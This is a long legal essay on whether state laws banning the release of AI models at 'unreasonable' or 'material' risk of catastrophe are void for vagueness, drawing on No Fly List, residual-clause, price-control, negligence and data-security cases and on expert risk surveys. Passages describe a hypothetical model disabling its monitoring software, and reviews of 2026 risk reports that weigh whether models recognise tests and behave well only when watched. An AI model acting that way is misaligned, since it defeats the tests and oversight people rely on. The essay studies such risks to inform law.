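Terrorist attacks on aircraft resemble AI catastrophes more than street crime does, because they are rare and can kill hundreds of people. The American government tries to prevent them partly by barring certain people from commercial flights, including people it has never charged with a crime. Four American citizens on this No Fly List argued that its criteria were vague. They lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a decision that federal trial courts in California must follow.

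The government puts someone on the list if it has a "reasonable suspicion" that the person poses a threat of committing at least one of the following:

- An act of international or domestic terrorism against an aircraft, an airline, its passengers or aviation security.
- An act of domestic terrorism against the United States homeland.
- An act of international terrorism against American government facilities abroad or the people who work there.
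- Any violent act of terrorism that the person is "operationally capable" of carrying out.

The four men objected that the criteria did not make clear what conduct would put people on the list, allowed the government to rely on lawful conduct, did not specify how great a risk counted as a "threat", and depended on inherently unreliable predictions. A forensic psychiatrist and a sociologist who specialised in risk assessment said they knew of no method that could reliably predict terrorism.

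The ACLU's *Reply Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2018) gave three reasons why *Jurek* and *Schall* should not decide the case. Jurek already had a murder conviction, and a judge had to find probable cause against juveniles like Martin, whereas no court had found that the men on the list had done anything illegal. Courts also had decades of experience predicting whether defendants would reoffend, but nobody had found valid indicators for extremely rare acts of terrorism. Finally, Jurek and Martin had hearings where they could challenge the evidence, and the men on the list did not.

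The brief's point about rare events is its most useful one for an AI developer. A parole board can learn from its bad predictions, since many released prisoners are arrested again and many are not. Officials predicting very rare attacks get little such feedback. Almost everyone they leave off the list will never attack anything, and when someone on the list doesn't attack, the officials can't easily tell whether they prevented an attack or made a mistake.

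The Ninth Circuit followed *Schall* and *Jurek* in holding that criteria are not vague merely because they require a prediction of crime. It did not rule that the predictions were accurate. In a footnote, the court said the differences the men had identified mattered more to their other claims, which challenged the government's procedures as unfair and its grounds for listing them as insufficient.

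The court also found that considering lawful conduct did not make the criteria vague, since the judges in *Schall* could consider a child's school situation and lack of parental control. It rejected the objection about the amount of risk because the laws in *Johnson* and *Dimaya* had combined an imprecise threshold with an imagined ordinary case. The No Fly List criteria required no ordinary case, since officials applied them to what a particular person had done.

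The judges were more sympathetic to the objection that the criteria did not identify the conduct that would put someone on the list. They called the lack of guidance about which associations, foreign travel or online activities were safe "a valid concern". They added that the Constitution may require more precision where it is possible and practical. But they did not decide whether more precision was required here, because each man had fair notice that his own alleged conduct would raise suspicion.

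These allegations were serious, though the men disputed them and the government never proved them at trial. The government said that one man had trained at a camp in Somalia and fought alongside a group that probably included members of al-Qaeda. It said another had distributed a terrorist's lectures, posted on the terrorist's website in favour of bombing Jewish settlements, and talked about his willingness to fight the United States in Iraq. The government told a third only that it had concerns about "the nature and purpose" of his trip to Yemen in 2010. The court read classified evidence that he could not see and concluded that he had fair notice too.

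The court relied on the government's internal rules to reject the argument about arbitrary enforcement. Under those rules, an agency that nominated someone for the list had to give specific supporting information, and a hunch was not enough. After rejecting the challenge as applied to these four men, the court declined to decide whether the criteria were invalid in general.

*Kashem* is probably the best authority for treating Alder's release as real-world conduct. The court accepted that a man's travel and online posts were real-world conduct from which officials could forecast an attack, even though the attack might never happen and experts doubted that anyone could predict it. By the same reasoning, a company's test results and its decision to release a model should count as real-world conduct too.

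But the ruling is less helpful in a borderline case like Alder. Most people would expect training with an armed group to attract the government's attention. It is much less obvious that a company should expect a lawsuit when its model helps 12 people out of 40 to solve a problem that 8 out of 40 could solve without it. The company could accept *Kashem* and still argue that it had no fair notice on these facts. That argument would be much harder to make for a company that released a model without filters after 36 of the 40 had succeeded.

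The two laws also differ in wording. "Reasonable suspicion" concerns the evidence officials have, so a judge can decide whether that evidence justified their concern without deciding how likely an attack was, whereas "unreasonable risk" concerns the danger itself. A law would be closer to the No Fly List criteria if it banned releasing a model when test results gave the developer reasonable grounds to expect a catastrophe.

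According to the ACLU, the government first described a listing as a prediction, said after the experts' evidence that it meant the person was a present threat, and went back to calling it a prediction on appeal. A court applying "unreasonable risk" to Alder would have to make a forecast even if an attorney general argued that the model's ability to help someone make a weapon is a present fact. Tests can measure that ability now, but the risk also depends on who will use the model and what they will do.

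### Which cases to compare

Forecasters often estimate how likely an event is by checking how often it has happened in similar cases. The estimate depends on which cases they treat as similar, a difficulty that philosophers call the reference-class problem.

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics are accurate, but they lead to opposite advice about whether he should move there. Statistics on English people with tuberculosis would be better, if anyone had collected them. But Smith also has a particular age, occupation and medical history, and a class of people who match him in every respect would contain only him.

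Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, recommended in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that people use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. This works well for a life insurer, which has records of millions of people, but for Alder the narrow classes contain almost no cases.

Suppose developers have released 300 reasonably capable AI models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each release carried the same independent chance *p* of causing one, the chance of no catastrophe in 300 releases would be (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, so the record is good evidence that the risk per release is below 1 in 100. But most of those models might have been useless to someone making a weapon. If only ten had given as much help as Alder, the same calculation would rule out only risks above about 26 per cent. The company would prefer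 to count all 300, while the attorney general would say that only the ten are relevant. Both classes are too small to show whether the true risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

Someone could also compare Alder with something other than AI models, such as past attempts to make biological weapons. Those attempts would show how often people fail at the steps Alder can't help with, but the people involved had no model to advise them. An expert who puts Alder's risk at 1 in 10,000 without counting cases has still decided which facts about Alder matter, and so faces the same problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem also affects other accounts of probability that are useful for guiding decisions.

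To find the ordinary case of a crime under the residual clause, judges had to decide which offences to group together and then what was typical of the group. Indiana's law on fleeing from the police, for example, covered both high-speed chases and drivers who were slow to stop. A developer can fairly say that choosing a comparison for Alder involves the same sort of judgement.

The residual clause made the problem worse, though, because judges had to ignore the details that would have narrowed the class and treat Johnson's offence simply as one example of shotgun possession. Under a release ban, the court can use everything the parties know about Alder to narrow the class to the relevant cases, though there may be few of them.

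A federal court faced a similar choice when it sentenced Charles Shonubi, whom officials caught smuggling heroin through a New York airport in 1991. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, and nobody had weighed those loads. The trial judge estimated the total using records of other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson, in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001), pointed out that Shonubi belonged to many other classes, including toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge. The appeals court rejected the estimate because it wanted evidence specific to Shonubi. It treated the lack of such evidence as a failure of proof, which suggests that a court could reject a poor comparison in Alder's case without striking down the law.

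The reference-class problem can't by itself make a law vague, because it arises whenever anyone estimates a risk. It usually does little harm. A man who drives fast into a crowd is dangerous whether the jury compares him with other speeding drivers, other drivers his age or other people who drive into crowds. The problem becomes serious when reasonable comparisons lead to different verdicts, as they do for Alder.

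### How remote is too remote?

The parties would also have to decide which later events count as part of the risk of releasing Alder. In *Johnson*, the U.S. Supreme Court raised this problem about the shotgun, asking "how remote is too remote?", and found no answer in the residual clause. Lower courts had disagreed about it in other cases. In classifying conspiracy, some judges considered only the danger of agreeing to commit a crime, while others included the chance that the conspirators would carry it out. Some judges thought that even a slight touch to a police officer could lead to violence. Others thought this view was unfair to officers, who are trained to respond calmly.

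Thomas excluded any risk that arose only if the offender voluntarily did something more, such as loading and using the shotgun. He compared possessing the gun to possessing burglary tools, whose owner still has to decide to break in. The government argued that people who possess such guns illegally usually mean to use them in crimes. Thomas replied that, even if this was true, the danger came from using the gun, not possessing it.

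His argument was about a further choice by the same offender, and a developer would want to extend it to choices by other people. If Johnson's own decision to fire a gun was too remote from possessing it, a stranger's decision to make a weapon seems even more remote from the release of Alder.

But Thomas accepted that attempted burglary and fleeing from the police could qualify, even though whether anyone gets hurt may depend on what a homeowner or an officer decides to do. He distinguished these crimes because they often or always invite a dangerous confrontation. Releasing Alder does not invite people to make weapons in that way, since nearly all its users will want help with ordinary tasks. On this reasoning, Alder is closer to a set of burglary tools, and arguably safer, because most people who have it have no criminal purpose. The argument would be weaker if a company advertised a model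 without safeguards to people seeking dangerous information.

Thomas's view has limited force against an AI law for another reason. He was interpreting the residual clause, not deciding how remote a harm the Constitution allows a legislature to consider. Only Kennedy agreed with this part of his opinion. The majority objected that Congress had not indicated how remote an injury could be, and the AI laws give more guidance on that. SB 1047 covered models that "materially enable" specified harms, and SB 53 refers to models that give expert-level help with weapons. Both plainly include misuse by other people. The first version of the RAISE Act went further and required the misuse to be a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

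Tort law has also long dealt with harm that reaches a victim through someone else's choice. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, says that a third person's act does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant negligent. A hospital that leaves dangerous drugs where a violent patient can reach them cannot defend itself by saying that the patient chose to take them. A court could use the same principle to decide whether misuse counts as part of Alder's risk, but it would still have to estimate how likely the misuse was.

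If the danger is that Alder will cause a catastrophe on its own, no criminal has to choose to do anything after the release for the harm to occur. The nearest equivalent in *Johnson* is the majority's example of a shotgun going off by accident while someone possesses it. Thomas's objection then has much less force, because it concerned further voluntary conduct by a person, and the law does not usually treat software as a person. A user might start the model, but could do so for an innocent reason, such as managing a company's computers.

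The forecast may nevertheless be harder to make. Courts and police know much less about why a model might attack a power grid than about why people commit murder and what usually stops them. Alder's test measured what people could do with the model's help, so it is poor evidence of what the model would do without supervision. The attorney general would need other evidence, such as records of Alder repeatedly disabling its monitoring software during trials. The court could then base its forecast on something Alder had done. Without such records, it would have to imagine the model's behaviour as well as the consequences, and the case would be much more like *Johnson*.

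## Whether the law must say how much risk is too much

Even if a court accepts a forecast of what a model might do, it still has to decide whether the risk was too great. The AI laws and bills describe that limit only with adjectives such as "unreasonable" and "material". Juries have long applied the word "unreasonable" in negligence cases. But in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a criminal law against "unreasonable" prices.

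### Sugar at twenty cents a pound

The Lever Act, a wartime law that Congress re-enacted in 1919, made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" rate for necessities. The penalty was up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. According to the Supreme Court, prosecutors charged a St. Louis grocery company over two sales of sugar, about 50 pounds for $10.07 and a 100-pound bag for $19.50, or roughly 20 cents a pound in each case. The Act did not specify a reasonable price for sugar or explain how to calculate one.

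Trial judges had tried to fill this gap, and the Court printed some of their attempts in a footnote. A Tennessee judge described a dealer who bought shoes at $8 a pair, bought more of them at $12 after the market rose, and sold them all at $18. He told a grand jury that the dealer was clearly profiteering on the first lot. But a judge in Washington state told a jury that a seller could charge the current market value plus expenses and a reasonable profit, and that the original cost hardly mattered. Under that instruction, the same dealer might have gone free. A Georgia judge started from peacetime prices, and one in North Carolina thought a seller could break the law even while losing money.

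These judges disagreed about what to measure, so a number alone would not have helped them. Suppose Congress had limited the markup to 50 per cent. The dealer could charge at most $12 for the cheaper shoes if the limit applied to what he paid for them, but $18 if it applied to what they would cost to replace.

The Court said the Act prohibited "no specific or definite act" and allowed "the widest conceivable inquiry". It considered the Act equivalent to a law making it a crime to do anything that a judge and jury considered unreasonable and against the public interest. The Court distinguished *Nash* and similar cases by saying that the wording or subject of those laws had supplied "a standard of some sort". It did not explain what makes a standard good enough, so the decision gives little direct help in telling a valid use of "unreasonable" from an invalid one.

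Justice Mahlon Pitney, joined by Brandeis, would have avoided the question because he thought the clause covered charges for services such as hauling and storage, not the price of sugar.

### What an unreasonable risk is weighed against

The usual explanation for why "unreasonable" works in negligence law is that juries know to weigh the danger against the burden of avoiding it. The best-known statement of this idea is in Judge Learned Hand's Second Circuit opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947).

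In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men working from a tug checked her lines while moving other barges, but the lines failed and six barges drifted away together. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Two tugs came to help and had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, and the man employed to look after her had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

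The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for his absence. Hand reviewed cases going back to 1843 and found no general rule. He concluded that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (*P*), the size of the loss if she did (*L*), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (*B*). Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, someone who fails to take a precaution is negligent if:

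*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand put no figures into the formula. He noted that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Invented figures show how the formula might apply to AI. Suppose a model could cause $1 billion of damage, and a $2 million safeguard would remove the danger. The developer would have a duty to add the safeguard if the probability of the damage were above 1 in 500, where the expected loss equals the cost of the safeguard. A probability of 1 in 2,000 gives an expected loss of $0.5 million, so the developer would have no duty to add it. A probability of 1 in 100 gives an expected loss of $10 million, which is enough to create the duty. If the safeguard removed only half the danger, the threshold would be 1 in 250.

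On this view, whether a risk is "unreasonable" depends on the cost of removing it as well as its probability. A developer could accept a 1 in 2,000 risk if removing it would cost $2 million, but not if it would cost $100,000. A legislature might therefore have a good reason not to set a fixed probability in the law.

The formula is harder to apply to a release ban, because the precaution is to keep the model off the market. Suppose releasing the model is worth $50 million. An expected loss of $10 million would justify buying the $2 million safeguard but not withholding the model. A court would have to decide which precaution to consider, whether the $50 million should include benefits to the public as well as the developer's profits, and how to compare money with deaths. The release bans in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act did not settle these questions.

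Hand himself came to doubt that anyone could do the calculation. In the Second Circuit's *Moisan v. Loftus et al* (1949), a passenger was hurt when a truck skidded on an icy road. To win, the passenger had to prove "gross" negligence, which Hand said differed from ordinary negligence in the amount of risk the driver had created. He wrote that courts never have statistics on the probability of an accident and cannot determine the possible injuries even approximately. He called attempts to put numbers on them "illusory" and said the formula was useful, if at all, for showing which factor mattered most in a particular case.

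In *Moisan* that factor was probability. Hand thought the chance of the truck leaving the road had been slight, since hard frosts were uncommon in April and the driver had mistaken the ice for water, and he ruled for the driver. But he admitted that the probability might not have been very different in an earlier case of gross negligence, and that he could say only that the difference seemed to be enough.

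A critic of AI risk laws can fairly quote *Moisan*, because a judge who could not estimate the chance of a truck skidding on ice would do worse with an unprecedented catastrophe. But *Moisan* also shows that courts can apply a standard without calculating anything. The parties in a negligence case know to bring evidence about how likely the accident was, how bad it could have been and what it would have cost to prevent. By contrast, the shoe dealer could not tell whether his original costs were relevant.

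A ban on releasing a model at "unreasonable risk" is closer to negligence law than to the Lever Act, because it names the harm and limits the inquiry to the danger of that harm. But the first court to apply the ban would have no past decisions about AI catastrophes to guide it, whereas Hand could consult a century of negligence decisions about barges and other vessels.

### A limit of one in a thousand

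A legislature could replace "unreasonable" with a number. Suppose it banned releasing any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a billion-dollar disaster, and two analysts assessed the same model. The figures below are invented, and each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts an attack | 0.05 | 0.2 |
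| The model makes the difference | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The attack succeeds | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Chance of disaster | 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) | 0.01 (1 in 100) |

The first analyst would allow the release and the second would forbid it. Their estimates differ by at most a factor of four on any one step, but by a factor of 20 overall. Their overall estimates are the two probabilities in the earlier example, so the analysts would also disagree about whether the developer owed the $2 million safeguard.

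A numerical threshold still settles how much risk the law allows, even though it doesn't settle how to measure that risk. If everyone accepted the first analyst's estimate of 1 in 2,000, the release would be lawful, and an attorney general could not argue that the risk was too high. If the law instead prohibited "unreasonable" risk, the parties could agree on the probability and continue to argue about whether it was acceptable.

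A legislature that set a numerical limit would also have to specify the period it covers. If the first analyst's estimate is for one year and the risk stays the same, the chance of a disaster over five years is about 1 in 400, which is above the limit. The legislature would also have to specify whether the limit applied to each model separately or to all of a company's models together, since a company could otherwise release ten models that were each just below it.

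Police can enforce a speed limit of 65 because they can measure a car's speed, but nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. A legislature could instead set a numerical threshold for something observable. The AI laws already do this when they use 10^26 computing operations to decide which models they cover. A release rule could use a test result, such as the share of volunteers who solve a laboratory problem with the model's help. The developer would then know whether it was complying. But the test might miss a dangerous model or block a harmless one, and the legislature would have to update it as models changed.

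### Comparing the likelihood words

The adjectives in risk laws differ in meaning, even though none of them specifies a probability. Two hypothetical risks of a $1 billion disaster illustrate this. The first has a probability of 1 in 100 and would cost $50 million to remove, while the second has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and would cost $100,000 to remove. The table shows whether each adjective applies to each risk, as its ordinary meaning suggests, using the Hand formula for "unreasonable".

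| Word | Question for the court | 1 in 100, costly to remove | 1 in 2,000, cheap to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | Could someone have anticipated the harm? | Yes | Yes |
| Material | Is the risk large enough to matter? | Probably | Arguably |
| Substantial | Is the risk large? | Arguably | Probably not |
| Unreasonable | Is the risk too large, given the cost of avoiding it? | No | Yes |

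"Foreseeable" sets the weakest limit. People can foresee very improbable events, and a developer can hardly call a danger unforeseeable after discussing it in its safety plan. SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" therefore limits which risks count mainly through the word "material".

"Material" and "substantial" both describe the size of a risk. "Material" seems to set a lower bar, but it leaves unclear whom the risk must matter to. A $10 million expected loss might be immaterial to a company with billions in revenue but very important to the town next to a chemical plant.

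Only "unreasonable" makes the cost of prevention part of the test, so it suits a release ban better than a disclosure law. A release ban should probably account for cost, since it would otherwise forbid useful products over dangers too expensive to be worth removing. Cost matters less for a disclosure law, because the public may want to know about a serious danger even if the developer has already taken every precaution it can afford.

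A court's reading of the word "likely" shows how much the choice can matter. Federal law treats a business practice as unfair if, among other things, it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule and brought a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory whose billing manager had installed a file-sharing program on her work computer. The program exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 patients. A data security company found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. When LabMD refused, the company reported LabMD to the FTC. There was no evidence that anyone had used the file to harm a patient.

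The FTC interpreted "likely" to mean a "significant risk", and said that a low probability could be enough if the possible injury was large. This is much like multiplying *P* by *L*. The Eleventh Circuit doubted that reading in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016). The dictionaries the FTC had cited defined "likely" with words like "probable" and "reasonably expected", and the court did not think the word could include something with a low likelihood. The court was deciding only whether to suspend the FTC's order during an appeal, so its interpretation was not final.

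If other courts took the same view, a law against releasing models "likely" to cause a catastrophe would not cover a model with even a 1 in 100 chance of causing one. "Unreasonable" and "material" leave more room to consider how bad the disaster would be, which may be the main reason to prefer them in a law about rare events.

### Thresholds in the courts since Johnson

The concession in *Johnson* about real-world conduct helps a law that uses "unreasonable risk", because the U.S. Supreme Court was discussing laws that use either that phrase or "substantial risk". The Ninth Circuit later relied on the concession when it upheld the No Fly List criteria.

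A state defending a release ban would need to do more than describe a developer so reckless that everyone would condemn it, because the Supreme Court struck down the price law in *L. Cohen Grocery* even though some prices would clearly have violated it.

Later in 2015, another federal appeals court came close to applying the Hand formula in a vagueness case. The FTC had sued a hotel company after hackers broke into its network three times. The company argued that it had no notice of what security the law required. The court said the rule on unfair practices required a cost-benefit analysis that included the probability and size of the harm to consumers and the cost of better security. It accepted that some cases would be borderline, but held that a company was not entitled to a rule precise enough to eliminate them.

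That decision supports the view that a law can be clear enough without a number if it identifies what to weigh. It is a limited precedent for AI, because the company had barely argued that the statute itself was vague. The alleged failures were also basic, such as having no firewall at critical points. The court thought the second attack should have made the danger obvious, whereas an AI developer would have no earlier catastrophe as a warning.

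The FTC had ordered LabMD to set up a data security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. On LabMD's appeal, the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), although it traced the FTC's standard to the law of negligence and assumed that careless data security could be an unfair practice. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the order contained no prohibitions and required LabMD to meet an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

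The problem was enforcement. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), an advocacy group, pointed out that a court needs clear and convincing evidence to find that someone has violated such an order. The judges thought the FTC could never prove to that standard that a security practice was unreasonable. They suggested that a narrower order, telling LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs, might have been easy to enforce.

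The 2018 LabMD decision was about an agency's order, so it does not make every statute that says "reasonable" vague. It would matter most if an attorney general asked a court to control a developer's future conduct, as SB 1047 would have allowed. An order to keep the risk of catastrophe reasonable would face the same objection as the order against LabMD. A court could much more easily enforce an order to restore a particular filter or finish a particular test before release, and the developer may already have promised to do so in the framework it published under SB 53.

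## Whether disagreement among experts makes a law vague

If two experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differed a thousandfold, a developer could argue in court that the law depends on a question nobody can answer. The state could reply that experts contradict each other in many trials, and that arson law is not vague just because they disagree about how a fire started. The outcome depends on whether the experts disagree about the facts or about which facts matter.

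### Facts that are hard to prove

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Williams* (2008) concerned a federal law against offering or requesting child pornography. The law applied to people who believed, or wanted someone else to believe, that the material showed real children, even if no such material existed. The Eleventh Circuit had struck the law down as vague, giving the example of an email headed "Good pics of kids in bed" with a photograph of toddlers asleep in pyjamas. The sender might be a proud grandparent, someone who liked forwarding cute photographs with suggestive titles, or a child molester hoping to trade. The Eleventh Circuit thought prosecutors could arguably charge all three.

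Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, answered that no reasonable jury would convict anyone on that email alone. He also thought the lower court made a more basic mistake by treating a law as vague because people could imagine close cases. Such cases are imaginable under almost any law, and the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt protects defendants in them. A law is vague if it leaves unclear which fact the government must prove.

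Whether a sender believed that a picture showed a real child is a question of fact. The evidence may be thin, but juries routinely infer beliefs from words and conduct. The laws against "annoying" and "indecent" behaviour that the Court had struck down depended instead on subjective judgements "without statutory definitions, narrowing context, or settled legal meanings". Similarly, a ban on knowingly selling forged paintings may be hard to enforce, but it would not be vague in the way that a ban on selling tasteless paintings would be.

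Unlike those laws, a ban on releasing AI models at "unreasonable risk" can define the harm and use a word familiar from negligence cases. But it depends on the size of a risk, which is harder to classify than a belief or a forgery. The burden of proof would also protect a developer less, because the attorney general would bring a civil case and would normally have to show only that the state's account was more likely true than not. Even so, a judge who found both sides' experts equally convincing should rule for the developer.

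### Disagreement among judges

Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Johnson*, Scalia used disagreement as evidence that the residual clause was vague. He relied on a remark in *L. Cohen Grocery* that repeated failures to establish a standard can show that a law lacks one. He also pointed to the many conflicts among federal appeals courts and quoted Alito's earlier complaint that the clause was "nearly impossible to apply consistently".

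Scalia accepted that clear laws also produce close cases, but he gave more weight to judges' disagreement about "the nature of the inquiry". His examples included the disputes about how remote an injury could be in cases on conspiracy and battery of a police officer. He also cited statutory rape, meaning sex with someone below the age of consent, where some judges concentrated on offenders much older than their victims while others tried to account for couples close in age.

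Better evidence would not have settled the disagreement about statutory rape. Even if researchers had recorded the ages in every case and found that half the offenders were much older than their victims, a judge would still have had to decide whether to classify the crime by the cases with a large age gap, the cases without one, or some average of the two.

Alito replied that courts had never treated conflicting interpretations as a reason to strike down a statute. Resolving such conflicts is one of the Supreme Court's main jobs, and it had decided only three residual clause cases in the eight years since *James*. He added that the justices see a skewed sample of cases, because lawyers usually ask them to review questions on which lower courts disagree. Nobody doubted, for instance, that the clause covered attempted rape. In *Sykes*, eight of the nine justices thought they could apply the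 clause in a principled way.

Skewed samples are a good reason not to judge a law by counting disagreements. They are a weaker answer to Scalia's claim that judges were asking different questions, although they suggest that for some crimes judges would have reached the same answer whichever question they asked.

The Court also said that when judges wrongly reject a vagueness challenge, the mistake shows up in later decisions that fail to make the law predictable. A company that challenges an AI law soon after it takes effect will have no such decisions to cite. If the law survives, the company's best evidence may come years later, after several courts have tried to decide what an "unreasonable" or "material" risk is.

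Expert disagreement cannot directly substitute for that record, because experts usually give evidence about the facts a statute makes relevant, and judges decide what the statute means. In *Schall*, the Court upheld a law that required predicting crime, despite evidence that experts could not do so reliably. A developer who cites expert disagreement as evidence of vagueness would need to show that the experts disagreed because the statute did not specify what to estimate.

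### How far apart the estimates are

AI experts disagree partly because they see the technology differently. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two main outlooks. One treats AI as a tool that people can control, and the other treats it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Of the respondents, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources. A lawyer could cross-examine an expert witness about such gaps in knowledge.

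Earlier surveys asked for probabilities, but they predate the AI models of 2025 and 2026, so the same people might answer differently now. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues) reports a 2022 tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) brought together 22 people, some concerned about the danger and others sceptical of it.

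| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | AI specialists; superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
| Karger and colleagues | AI specialists; superforecasters | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 12%; 2.13% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | 5% |
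| Grace and colleagues | A different group of AI researchers | The same outcome, because humans cannot control AI | None given | 10% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Concerned group; sceptics | AI causes an existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20%; 0.12% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Concerned group; sceptics | AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being | Next 1,000 years | 40%; 30% |

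Some of this spread comes from the wording. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median was twice as high for the question about losing control of AI as for a broader question that also covered other causes of the same outcome, such as deliberate misuse. Since the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, the respondents were probably reacting to what each question brought to mind.

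Rosenberg and colleagues found a disagreement that did not depend on wording. Both groups estimated the probability of the same outcome by the same date, and the concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times higher. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The researchers had chosen people who disagreed, so the gap is probably wider than among experts in general. The groups' estimates were much closer for a broader set of harms over a thousand years, which suggests they disagreed more about how soon AI would do great harm, and how severe it would be, than about whether it ever would.

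A court applying a release ban would have to judge one company's model, whereas the surveys asked about all future AI. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 20 per cent might still think that a particular model is safe to release. The harms that the AI laws cover are also much smaller than extinction, and therefore more likely.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

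A dispute in 2026 was closer to what a court would have to decide, because it concerned particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger from the company's own AI systems, including the danger of misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards were likely, or in some cases "somewhat likely", to prevent a catastrophe. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

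METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk as of July was indeed low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

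The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic itself listed several ways it might be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. This matters because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

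An example with invented figures shows why this matters even if both sides agree that the risk is low. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerously misaligned before anyone tests it, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If they detect 90 per cent of dangerous models, passing them reduces the chance to about 1 in 90. If they detect only 20 per cent, the chance falls to about 1 in 12. In its March review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had disagreed with the company mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were.

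The October review is limited evidence about how much independent experts agree. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

METR and Anthropic seem to have been answering the same question about misalignment. They disagreed about how much the tests and safeguards showed, and better tests could narrow that disagreement. Under *Williams*, this looks like difficulty in proving a fact. If a state had sued over those models under a release ban, METR's agreement that the risk was low would have helped Anthropic. It would help less with a more capable model, because METR based it mainly on those models' limited capabilities.

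METR and Anthropic also disagreed about the risks of AI systems automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but added that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

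Some of the uncertainty about automated research was about how to interpret the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge which interpretation is better, but a court could order a company to produce such evidence.

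Suppose a developer's published framework under SB 53 requires extra safeguards once its models "substantially accelerate" AI research. The developer might measure how much more code its engineers produce, while the attorney general's expert measures how much faster new models appear. They could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the developer had crossed its threshold. This resembles the disagreement among judges in *Johnson*, and the developer could prevent it by naming a measure in its framework.

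Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that the risk of losing control of AI was hard to measure because there were no settled methods for testing whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on the tests. Companies also don't usually make standardised claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify.

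People can dispute how to measure something while agreeing about what they want to measure. Before reliable thermometers existed, for example, two people could disagree about which of two rooms was hotter and still understand the question. A critic of AI risk laws could point to experts' disputes over method and argue that courts would lack a method as well as an answer. But the judges in *Johnson* had a different problem, because they had to decide what to measure before they could choose a method.

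### Whether a single event has a true probability

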